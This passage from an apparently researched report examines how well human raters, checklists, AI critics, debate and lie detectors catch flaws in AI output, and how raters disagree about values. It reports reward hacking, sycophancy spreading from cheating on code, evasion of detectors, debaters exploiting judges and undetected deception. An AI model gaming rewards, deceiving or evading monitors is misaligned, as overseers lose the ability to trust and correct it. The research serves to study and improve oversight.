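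The five frequent users then judged four more sets, and a majority vote among them was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. For the last set, Russell and colleagues paid them to write down the clues they used and compiled these into a guidebook. The researchers then told o1-pro, an OpenAI model, to write articles that would fool a reader who followed the guidebook. The majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in that set.

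Individual readers sometimes failed in much the same way as lists do. One reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. This reader caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles, which used many contractions, and none of the articles o1-pro wrote to evade detection. Another reader relied heavily on typical AI words. When the articles came from Claude, which overuses different words, this reader missed 20% of them and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones.

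The majority vote still worked despite these failures because the readers looked at different things. One noticed names, since most of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah. Another considered how the article flowed, and a third asked whether the quotations sounded like real speech. If the readers' mistakes on the last set were independent, a majority would catch about 97% of the AI articles even though one reader caught none. Five readers using the same checklist might well miss the same article.

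Russell and colleagues also gave the guidebook to AI models acting as detectors. With it, GPT-4o caught 80% of o1-pro's ordinary articles, up from 57%. But GPT-4o caught only one of the 30 articles that o1-pro wrote to evade the guidebook, compared with two when it didn't have the guidebook. A second model, o1, did worse with the guidebook even on ordinary articles. People might make better use of it, but the experiment did not test the guidebook with inexperienced readers.

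Experience seems to have taught the frequent users things that are hard to put in a list. Inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, while the frequent users knew which words models overuse. They also knew what human writing looks like, so when o1-pro's articles showed fewer of the usual signs of AI, they looked harder for signs of a human author, such as a journalist repeating "says" where a model would switch to "notes" or "explains". They even noticed new signs of AI, such as the unusually frequent use of titles like "Dr." in articles written to evade detection.

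A list of faults cannot include everything a good answer should contain. A doctor who knows how to treat patients on lithium can notice a missing blood test without a warning that chatbots leave out blood tests, just as these readers noticed that an article lacked a human touch.

There were only five such readers, though, and the models date from 2024. The readers also learned their skill from past AI text, so they might all fail to recognise text from a very different model. Recognising AI text is also a different skill from judging its quality. In RLHF, a model usually writes all the answers, so a rater needs to know whether an answer is right, and long use of chatbots may not teach that.

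### Detectors and unfamiliar exploits

Tests of automated detectors show more directly how far knowledge of one fault helps with another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers trained each detector on sycophancy, needless length, or gaming the score on programming tasks, then tested it on the other two faults. They measured how often a detector rated a random faulty output as more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing would score 50%.

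Detectors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, scored 75 to 77%. When either the training or the test involved programming, scores fell to 55–62%. Sycophancy and padding may share features that a detector can learn, since both are ways of pleasing a reader, but gaming a programming task leaves different traces. A checklist that covers flattery may therefore make raters more alert to padding but offer little help with code.

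Models also carried their exploits over to new tasks. Training a model to cheat on programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. A developer who has seen a model exploit only one kind of task should therefore not assume it will behave well on others.

In the benchmark with 54 categories, the best model caught 45% of the hacks when it judged each record separately and 63% when it could compare several records. Comparison helps because an unusual record stands out even if nobody has described what is wrong with it. Models had more trouble with hacks that depended on the meaning of the task than with hacks visible in the form of the code. Checklists are better suited to hacks visible in the code, because a rater can match a pattern without understanding the purpose of the work.

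Reviewers sometimes catch most hacks. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a reviewer who could read the full record of each run cleared only 33 of 505 confirmed hacks. However, the models had permission to cheat, so they perhaps had little reason to hide it.

All these results concern automated detection, so they are only indirect evidence about people. A person may generalise better than a detector, but may also be more easily distracted by a list.

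### When a list is worth using

The best defence of checklists is that they help raters catch the most common faults with little effort. Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 bad answers have a listed fault, and that raters without the list catch half of the listed faults and half of the others, or 50 bad answers in total. With the list, they catch 90% of the listed faults but only 40% of the others, because they are concentrating on what is listed. Their total rises to 80 (72 + 8).

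After more training on the raters' verdicts, perhaps only 10 of every 100 bad answers have a listed fault. Raters with the list would then catch 9 of those 10 and 36 of the other 90, for a total of 45, compared with 50 without the list. With these numbers, the list helps when more than a fifth of the bad answers have a listed fault. The real figures would differ from task to task, and the calculation ignores good answers that raters reject because the answers happen to show a listed sign.

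A checklist is therefore most useful when the model does not learn from the supervisor's verdicts, such as when someone checks a finished model's answers before using them. It also suits faults that are bad in themselves, such as invented citations, because training that removes them improves the model. Length and confident wording are only signs of a possible fault, so training can remove them without improving anything.

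Developers can also update a list, but an update helps only until the model adapts. That time can be short when the list is public, as with Humanizer, which updates automatically when Wikipedia's list does. A developer could keep some entries from the raters whose verdicts train the model and give them only to separate reviewers. If the signs the raters know about become rare but the hidden ones do not, the model has probably learned to avoid the raters' list without otherwise improving. For the same reason, the expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o were better evidence than users' approval.

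Finally, a checklist can state principles instead of patterns of known failures. "Open each source and see whether it supports the claim" applies to invented citations, real sources that the model misread, and forms of misquotation that nobody has seen yet. It does not go out of date when a model's style changes, and a model can satisfy it only by citing sources that support its claims, or by citing none.

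But principles require more of the rater. Opening every source takes time, and raters may disagree about what counts as support. Frame-of-reference training could reduce the disagreement by having raters apply the principle to sample answers and then learn the correct verdicts, but somebody has to know those verdicts. Some principles also require knowledge of the subject. "Ask what important information is missing" is good advice for the ibuprofen answer, but only a rater who knows about lithium levels can follow it.

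## Are AI-written critiques a better remedy for missed flaws than training?

An AI system can tell a lay rater in seconds that the ibuprofen answer leaves out the blood test, whereas a pharmacology course would take months. In experiments, AI-written critiques have helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and the gain looks larger than general debiasing training would produce. Critiques help most when the rater can check the flaws they point out. If he has to trust a critique without checking it, he may only replace the first model's mistakes with the critic's.

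### How developers build and use a critic

A critic is a language model trained to list what is wrong with an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues built one at OpenAI and described it in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People read a text and a model's summary of some aspect of it, then wrote down the summary's natural flaws, meaning mistakes that models make without being told to. The team then trained a model to imitate these critiques. For example, one summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

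Natural flaws are harder to learn from when the work is difficult, because the people who grade the critiques may miss the same flaws as the critic. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, therefore relied mostly on planted flaws. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise computer code:

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug and described it as if reporting it in a review.
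2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code. The contractor rated them on whether they caught the bug, whether they invented problems and how good they were overall.
4. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that scored well.

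Since the contractors had planted the bugs themselves, they could tell whether a critique had caught them.

A rater can then read an answer alongside the critique, reject the comments that seem wrong, add her own and give a verdict. In one test, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name (for example, "/safedir-old") would also pass. A programmer who had not thought of this can confirm it immediately. But the same critique also exaggerated less serious issues, so she still has to decide which comments matter.

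### What people find with and without a critic

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Those who also saw eight suggestions from an AI critic listed about 50% more faults. To check that these were real, the researchers had other people write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw that its writer had noted down. People found 45% of the hidden flaws with the critic's help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted group's criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted group's, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

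The critiques also lowered ratings. People who didn't see critiques found a fault in 54% of the model's own summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. People who saw them found a fault in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

For CriticGPT, the comparison group consisted of contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues also compared people, critics and teams on code with natural bugs that a rater had already caught:

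| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Pairing a person with the critic did not improve coverage but removed some false alarms. This helps because critics that list more problems catch more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

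CriticGPT was also tested on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated them that low only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted flaws that were not there. On the other hand, the critic was trained on code, and most of these answers were not code.

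In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no clear difference. The model had needed many attempts to produce any correct solutions to such problems, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the incorrect ones. RLHF tends to leave errors that are hard to spot, so this test may be a better guide to training than the tests with easier bugs.

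McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on critic-assisted verdicts produces a better model. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but add new ones, and that consistent biases could make training worse. Raters who read the same critic's comments may all make the same mistake.

### Showing raters the evidence without the verdict

An AI assistant can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching its errors. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about research at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) explained that the team therefore looks separately at cases where the assistant is right and cases where it is wrong. If people do worse with the assistant than without it on the cases it gets wrong, they trust it too much.

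In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters had to decide whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Working alone, the assistant judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

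The people did better than the assistant on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of them, and the assistant on 60.5%. Leaving just these sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested different kinds of help on these 280 sentences. Individual raters without help scored 67.3%. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations scored 73.3%. They did better than unaided raters when the assistant's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts scored 86% when it was right but did clearly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from trusting the verdicts too much.

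With the quotations, people and the assistant together reached 91.3% on the whole set. This is one of the few experiments in which people improved the results of an AI system that outperformed them. It worked because the assistant's confidence predicted its mistakes well and the quotations came word for word from real web pages. A critic for the ibuprofen answer could likewise quote a drug leaflet's advice on lithium, which even a lay rater could compare with the answer.

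### Debate as a pair of critiques

When a single AI critic reviews an answer, the critic's own mistakes may go unchallenged because nobody responds to it. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and criticise each other's arguments in front of a judge. If one claims that it is safe to take ibuprofen for a week while on lithium, the other can quote the leaflet's warning against combining them. The method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

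Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science fiction story and argued over a question about it. The judges had not read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates. When they instead questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, they were right in 74% of cases. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time.

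Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers and often repeated quotations.

Debate may become more useful as debaters get better at arguing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI systems as both debaters and judges. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser became more persuasive. In the same study, human judges who had not seen the source text were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% of the time without one, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

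In both experiments the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, so an honest debater could settle many disputes with a quotation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before non-expert judges. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a separate group with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

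The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would give 50%. The groups also started from different levels, and the nine-point gap between them at the end could easily be due to chance. Pooling the judges' verdicts and giving confident judges more weight helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate brought no further improvement.

Developers would like to automate the judge's job too, but results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also describe research that used debate to train models. In one experiment, there was less reward hacking than with ordinary AI feedback, while in another the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

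### Is debate better than reading the model's answer?

Recchia and colleagues point out that many experiments make the comparison with a single adviser too easy for debate. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so copying it is no better than guessing. A real model is usually right, and a supervisor can read its answer. In their own experiment with arguments for both sides, people did no better than if they had copied the model. They note that an earlier set of experiments with AI judges also found no consistent overall advantage for debate over a model that argues for the answer it prefers, although debate did help when that answer was wrong.

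Carro and colleagues' figures show the same difficulty. Before any debate, the five commercial models they tested as judges answered about 85 to 93% of the questions correctly. People who read a debate got 57.6% right, so they would have done far better by copying any one model's answers.

However, a supervisor who copies a model catches none of its errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, a supervisor who copies it also scores 90%. A judge who scores only 80% but catches half the errors still provides information that copying does not, although she also rejects many good answers. Experiments therefore need to report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers, as Recchia and colleagues did.

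The human evidence also doesn't settle what happens with much stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can mislead a judge even with truthful evidence, by the way they frame it. In earlier experiments, debaters won by hiding flaws in arguments too complicated to check.

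### How good is the critic's own judgement?

Finding a flaw is different from judging how much it matters, and CriticGPT exaggerated some minor issues. A critic that misjudges how much flaws matter could still be useful. It might point out that a planned experiment has no comparison group, and a human expert could then decide how serious that is. But a rater who left the overall verdict to such a critic would repeat its mistakes.

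A critic may also fail to mention flaws that it could detect. Saunders and colleagues found that models were worse at explaining a summary's flaw than at telling that the summary was flawed, and larger models did not clearly narrow the gap. McAleese and colleagues found that critics can also catch flaws that a detector misses. They trained a separate model only to classify whether code had been tampered with. In the 10% of cases where that model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

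Another aid is a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, rather than its answer, to estimate whether the answer is deceptive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) sent the answers it flagged to an expensive, trusted labeller and the rest to a cheap one. They set the detector to flag 99% of the deceptive answers in the training data. After training, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest.

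This could help when a model gives a smooth answer that it internally represents as false, but probably not when the model is mistaken. The detector also became unreliable when its training data differed from the test data. When set to catch 90% of deceptive answers, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers when the data were similar, but up to 14% when they weren't. For Qwen, another family of models, the rate rose from 1.9% to as much as 67%.

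### Critiques and training compared

Critiques seem to work better than training against bias. The doctor with a hunch already knows about the blood test, so a critique only has to draw her attention to it. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, people found 27% of hidden flaws on their own and 45% with the critic's help. The average debiasing course improves scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which by a rough conversion would have raised the 27% to about 36%. The courses and the experiment involved very different tasks, though, and some of the critic's gain may have come from supplying knowledge.

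Training still works when no critique is available and does not require anyone to trust a second model. A course might also help the doctor question a bad critique that agrees with her hunch.

When raters lack knowledge, a critique can supply a fact about any subject, while two hours of medical study helped doctors only with the diseases they had studied. But a rater who lacks the knowledge will also find it hard to notice when the critic invents a flaw. For example, a critic might object that nobody should take ibuprofen with paracetamol. Most adults can safely take both, but a lay rater may not know that and may reject a good answer.

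Invented flaws do more harm as models improve. Suppose a critic reports a serious flaw in 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones. If half of all answers are bad, 80% of its reports are correct. If only one answer in ten is bad, the share falls to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

A rater who believed every report would then mostly be rejecting good answers. This is another reason to have critics quote evidence.

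For manipulation, a critic's value depends largely on whether it has the same blind spots as the rater. Suppose the rater misses 10 of 100 kinds of mistake and the critic misses 20. If their blind spots are unrelated, only about two kinds should get past both, which is as good as the course in the earlier example. But if the critic's 20 include all 10 of the rater's, the critic gives no protection. Training a critic on raters' approval makes overlap more likely, because it rewards objections that raters find convincing. Planted flaws reduce this risk, since the rater knows what the critic should have found, but they cannot remove it, because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of. Using a critic from another developer may also help, although models trained on similar text may still share mistakes.

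Critics could also work during a conversation. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second model follows a person's chat with an AI that may be trying to manipulate them, and can privately warn the person. The difficulty, as with any warning, is that the person has to know when to ignore it.

Neither AI-written critiques nor training settles a disagreement about values. If the two raters disagree about whether the chatbot should have pressed the patient to ring her doctor, a critique in favour of pressing her gives them no new facts and may just push both towards the critic's standard.

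### The experiment that would decide

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns raters to both training and AI critiques. The closest evidence comes from later rounds of Jain and colleagues' research, after their raters had gained practice. Unaided raters' accuracy on the 280 hard sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, a slightly larger gain than the six points that quotations had added earlier. In these later rounds, the quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the assistant's full report, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

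Practice may therefore remove the need for an aid and even make the aid harmful. But the researchers did not assign practice at random, and weaker raters may have dropped out. The raters also practiced checking facts, so the result provides little evidence about general courses on bias.

A better test would randomly assign raters to one of four groups. The table shows the share of hidden flaws each group might find. The first row comes from Saunders and colleagues, and the second adds the average benefit of debiasing training, assuming the two remedies work independently.

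| | Without a critique | With a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained raters | 27% | 45% |
| Trained raters | 36% | 55% |

If trained raters with a critique found only about 45%, training would add nothing when a critic was available. If they found well over 55%, training would be helping them use critiques better. A second version could replace the debiasing course with practice in checking critiques, which may be the more useful skill. If some of the critiques contained invented flaws, this design could show whether raters tend to ignore AI help or follow it slavishly, which AISI lists as an open question.

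Raters would also need to judge sound answers, so that the researchers could tell whether they were judging better or had only become more suspicious. A test some months later, without critiques, would show what each group had retained. The most informative and most expensive step would be to train a separate model on each group's verdicts and have experts look for the kinds of flaw that both raters and critics had missed.

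## Can training settle disagreements about values?

Training can lead raters with different values to give the same verdicts, but only by teaching them a standard that somebody has chosen. People can check that standard against medical knowledge when the question is whether an answer leaves out a blood test that doctors recommend, but they have nothing similar to use when the question is how hard a chatbot should press a patient to ring her doctor.

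### Three psychiatrists and one set of instructions

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of possible harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice answers and discussing where they differed.

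They still agreed poorly. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V stands for variance. V(raters) is large when some raters are stricter than others, and V(rest) covers everything else, including slips and disagreements about particular answers. An ICC of 1 means that all raters gave each answer the same mark, and an ICC near 0 means that differences between the answers explain almost none of the variation in marks. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI system).

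Raters can have a low ICC even when they rank answers the same way. Suppose one rater scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter one scores them 1, 2 and 3. Both put the answers in the same order, but V(answers) is 1, V(raters) is 2 and the residual variance is 0, so the ICC is only 0.33. In most RLHF, a rater compares answers with one another, so her strictness cancels out. The ICC also falls when all the answers are about equally good, because there is little difference to detect.

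Strictness explains much of the result for boundaries. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In a later interview, C said an answer earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues trace such differences to three clinical outlooks. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer may make them close the chat. Expert C asked whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. The researchers conclude that this is a disagreement about values, and they doubt that more calibration would help.

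That is plausible for boundaries, but the evidence is not conclusive. The interviews came after the ratings, and Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed how easily people explain choices they never made. Some of the dispute may depend on facts that nobody knows, such as whether reminding suicidal people that they are talking to an AI makes them more likely to ring a helpline. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we can't tell how often they would have rated the same answer differently a second time.

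The researchers single out suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects. On answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, the three marks lay 0.60 points from their average, compared with 0.46 on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). But answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations were just as disputed. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small on a five-point scale, so the psychiatrists disagreed nearly as much about everything else.

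### Disagreement in larger groups

People disagree even about how much it matters that a model shares their values. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. Before the conversations, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much various qualities in a model mattered to them. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with averages between 86 and 89. The average for having a model that shared their values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, which puts about two-thirds of people between 28 and 80.

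The participants all spoke English, and most were white, Western and educated, so people worldwide probably disagree more than they did. They also chose their own topics, so two people who gave different ratings had usually seen different conversations. The dataset contains few cases of people disagreeing about the same reply.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by having every rater judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After the researchers removed careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with the usual three to five. Raters who shared a background did not all agree with one another. The racial or ethnic group with the most internal agreement varied by measure, with Latine raters first on one and white raters first on two others.

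Removing careless raters shows how hard it is in practice to tell values from errors. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 people, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. A similar filter might have thrown out Expert C's marks for boundaries, although C was applying a definite standard that the answers seldom met.

### What averaging does to a disagreement

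Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train one reward model on them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters want different things, this model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

Fitting adjusts the reward model's scores until the total wins it predicts for each answer are about the same as the total in the data. The model can predict more wins for an answer only by giving it a higher score, so an answer with more total wins ends up with a higher score, regardless of which answers it beat or who preferred it. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

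Suppose raters compare three replies to the woman who takes lithium, all of which describe the risk accurately. Reply A leaves the decision to her. Reply B urges her to ring her doctor first. Reply C refuses to discuss doses until she has. A majority of 55% care most about her freedom to choose and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 45% put caution first and rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's reply to each column's.

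| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Reply B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Reply C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

Most raters prefer A to either alternative, but B gets the highest score, so the model learns to urge her to call her doctor. The raters made no mistakes, so teaching them about bias or pharmacology would not change the result.

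B may well be a good choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. But choosing a compromise over the majority's favourite is a decision about values, and here it results from a statistical method that the developer probably chose for other reasons.

The result also depends on a reply that nobody ranks first. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have won 55% to 45%. The unpopular replies a developer happens to include can therefore affect which of two popular replies a model learns to give.

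Raters can exploit this too. If the majority pretended to rank the replies A, C, B, A would win with a sum of 1.10, against 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport what they want. Paid raters seldom know enough about the other votes to do this, but an organised group of users might.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2 points per user (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of the comparisons favor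 answers that omit it, so the model learns to leave it out.

The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking people how strongly they feel would supply the missing information, but it would also reward people who exaggerate. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Recruiting more raters does not solve the problem, though it can appear to. If k raters judge each answer, the ICC of their average mark is

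k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The psychiatrists' overall ICC was 0.269 for a single rater, which gives 0.525 for the average of all three. The average of nine similar raters would have an ICC of 0.77, which counts as excellent, even though the nine would disagree with one another as much as the three did. Their average would be a steady measure of the group's mix of outlooks, which would depend on whom the developer had recruited.

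### Teaching a common standard

Another way to get agreement is frame-of-reference training. Raters practise on sample cases, then learn the correct marks and the reasons for them. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 45-minute courses that taught students to rate videos of managers on qualities such as decisiveness and tact.

The measured effects are fairly large. In *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) report that Roch and colleagues found an average gain in accuracy of d = 0.50, while an earlier review of far fewer studies, by Woehr and Huffcutt in 1994, found 0.83. Like the g used for debiasing courses, d is measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.50 is about twice the average effect of debiasing courses, and means that the average trained rater is more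 accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

But accuracy here means how closely a trainee's marks match those of a panel of experts. In the studies that Gorman and colleagues analysed, the panel was three graduate students with about three years' experience of assessing managers, who watched each video separately and then agreed on final marks together. Gorman and colleagues acknowledge that experts often disagree before such a discussion, and that researchers define the true score, the standard trainees are measured against, in different ways. If a panel had valued decisiveness more and tact less, trainees who learned its standard would have counted as equally accurate.

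Part of the training may produce agreement without accuracy. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) tested each part of a course separately against a demanding control group. Practice in rating made people more accurate, and feedback on it made them more accurate still. Lessons about the standard made raters agree more with one another, but no more accurate than the control group.

Medical schools use similar training for the examiners who watch students treat patients or actors. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that some courses made marks slightly more accurate or consistent, while others made no difference or just made examiners stricter. The largest randomised trial, by Yeates and colleagues (2026), involved 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. The trained examiners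 spent 35 minutes on two sample performances with agreed marks. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on borderline students, and the examiners with the most unusual standards moved closer to the rest.

### Accuracy or obedience

Agreement among raters after training is evidence of accuracy when the trainer's standard can be checked against something outside the course. If a trainer taught raters that a missing blood test does not matter, some patients who followed advice the raters approved would be poisoned, and other doctors could show that the trainer was wrong. If a trainer taught raters that a chatbot must always tell patients to ring their doctor, the harms and benefits would also show up eventually, but people could still disagree about how to weigh them against a patient's freedom.

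A developer could try to tell factual disagreements from value disagreements by training two randomly chosen groups of raters to opposite standards. On a factual question with good evidence available, the group taught the false standard should have more trouble learning it, because its members would keep meeting cases that didn't fit. If both groups learned equally well and the members of each ended up in full agreement, that agreement would reflect only what they had been taught. The test would be less informative about facts that raters can't observe, since people may learn a false belief about such facts as readily as a true one.

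*Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (Edwards, Yeates and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 examiners who had compared their own marks with an agreed mark. Some moved towards the agreed mark and others dismissed it, especially when the reasons for it were unconvincing. Raters who change their minds because of a reason may have learned something about the answer, whereas those who change only because the trainer gave a different mark have learned about the trainer's view.

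Jafari and colleagues give this as a reason not to calibrate experts for longer. They argue that if long discussions bring experts to a shared view, their marks measure conformity instead of independent professional judgement. They may be too pessimistic about their own case. A rule capping the boundaries mark at 2 for answers without an explicit reminder would have removed much of the gap between A and C in a minute. But the rule would have adopted C's view without giving A any more reason to think it right.

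A developer may need raters to follow a policy even when they disagree with it. Courts expect judges to apply laws they would have voted against, and a company may reasonably want its chatbot to follow one policy on drug questions instead of 40 contractors' personal views. Raters who have learned the policy can apply it consistently, but their agreement isn't evidence that the policy is right. People who object to the policy should argue with those who wrote it, and they can do that only if the developer publishes it.

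### Would fully informed people agree?

Some philosophers think that people would stop disagreeing about values if they knew enough and reasoned well enough. If these philosophers are right, apparent disagreements about values are a very persistent mixture of bias and ignorance, which training might in principle remove.

Michael Smith defends this hope in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argues that when we say someone has a reason to act, we mean that fully rational people would all want that person to act that way. He expects fully rational people to agree because moral argument has already produced agreement on questions that once divided people just as deeply, such as slavery and the rights of women. He thinks some disputes persist because one side follows an authority instead of thinking the matter through.

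In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton gives a different reason to expect some movement towards agreement. He holds that the right thing to do is what would be rational if everybody's interests counted equally and one had full information. A society that ignores some group's interests tends to face unrest, which pushes it to change its rules to take that group into account. This tendency can fail for long periods, and Railton accepts that a person who doesn't care about others may see what is right and remain unmoved. Full information could therefore lead people to agree about what is right while they still disagree about what to do.

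Richard Brandt reached a less hopeful conclusion after studying the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children played so roughly with captured birds that the birds were often injured and soon died, and adults saw little wrong with this. Brandt looked for a difference in factual belief that might explain the adults' attitude, such as thinking that birds feel no pain, and found none. He concluded that the Hopi and most white Americans probably differed in a basic attitude. Critics such as Michele Moody-Adams reply that an outsider can hardly be sure that two communities understand an act in the same way.

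In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias discuss an experiment in which researchers sent employers across the United States a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted having killed a man in a fight over his honour. Employers in the South replied more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant admitted having stolen a car instead, replies hardly differed between the regions. Doris and Plakias argue that ignorance, self-interest or poor reasoning does not obviously explain such differences, so some moral disagreement would probably persist under ideal conditions.

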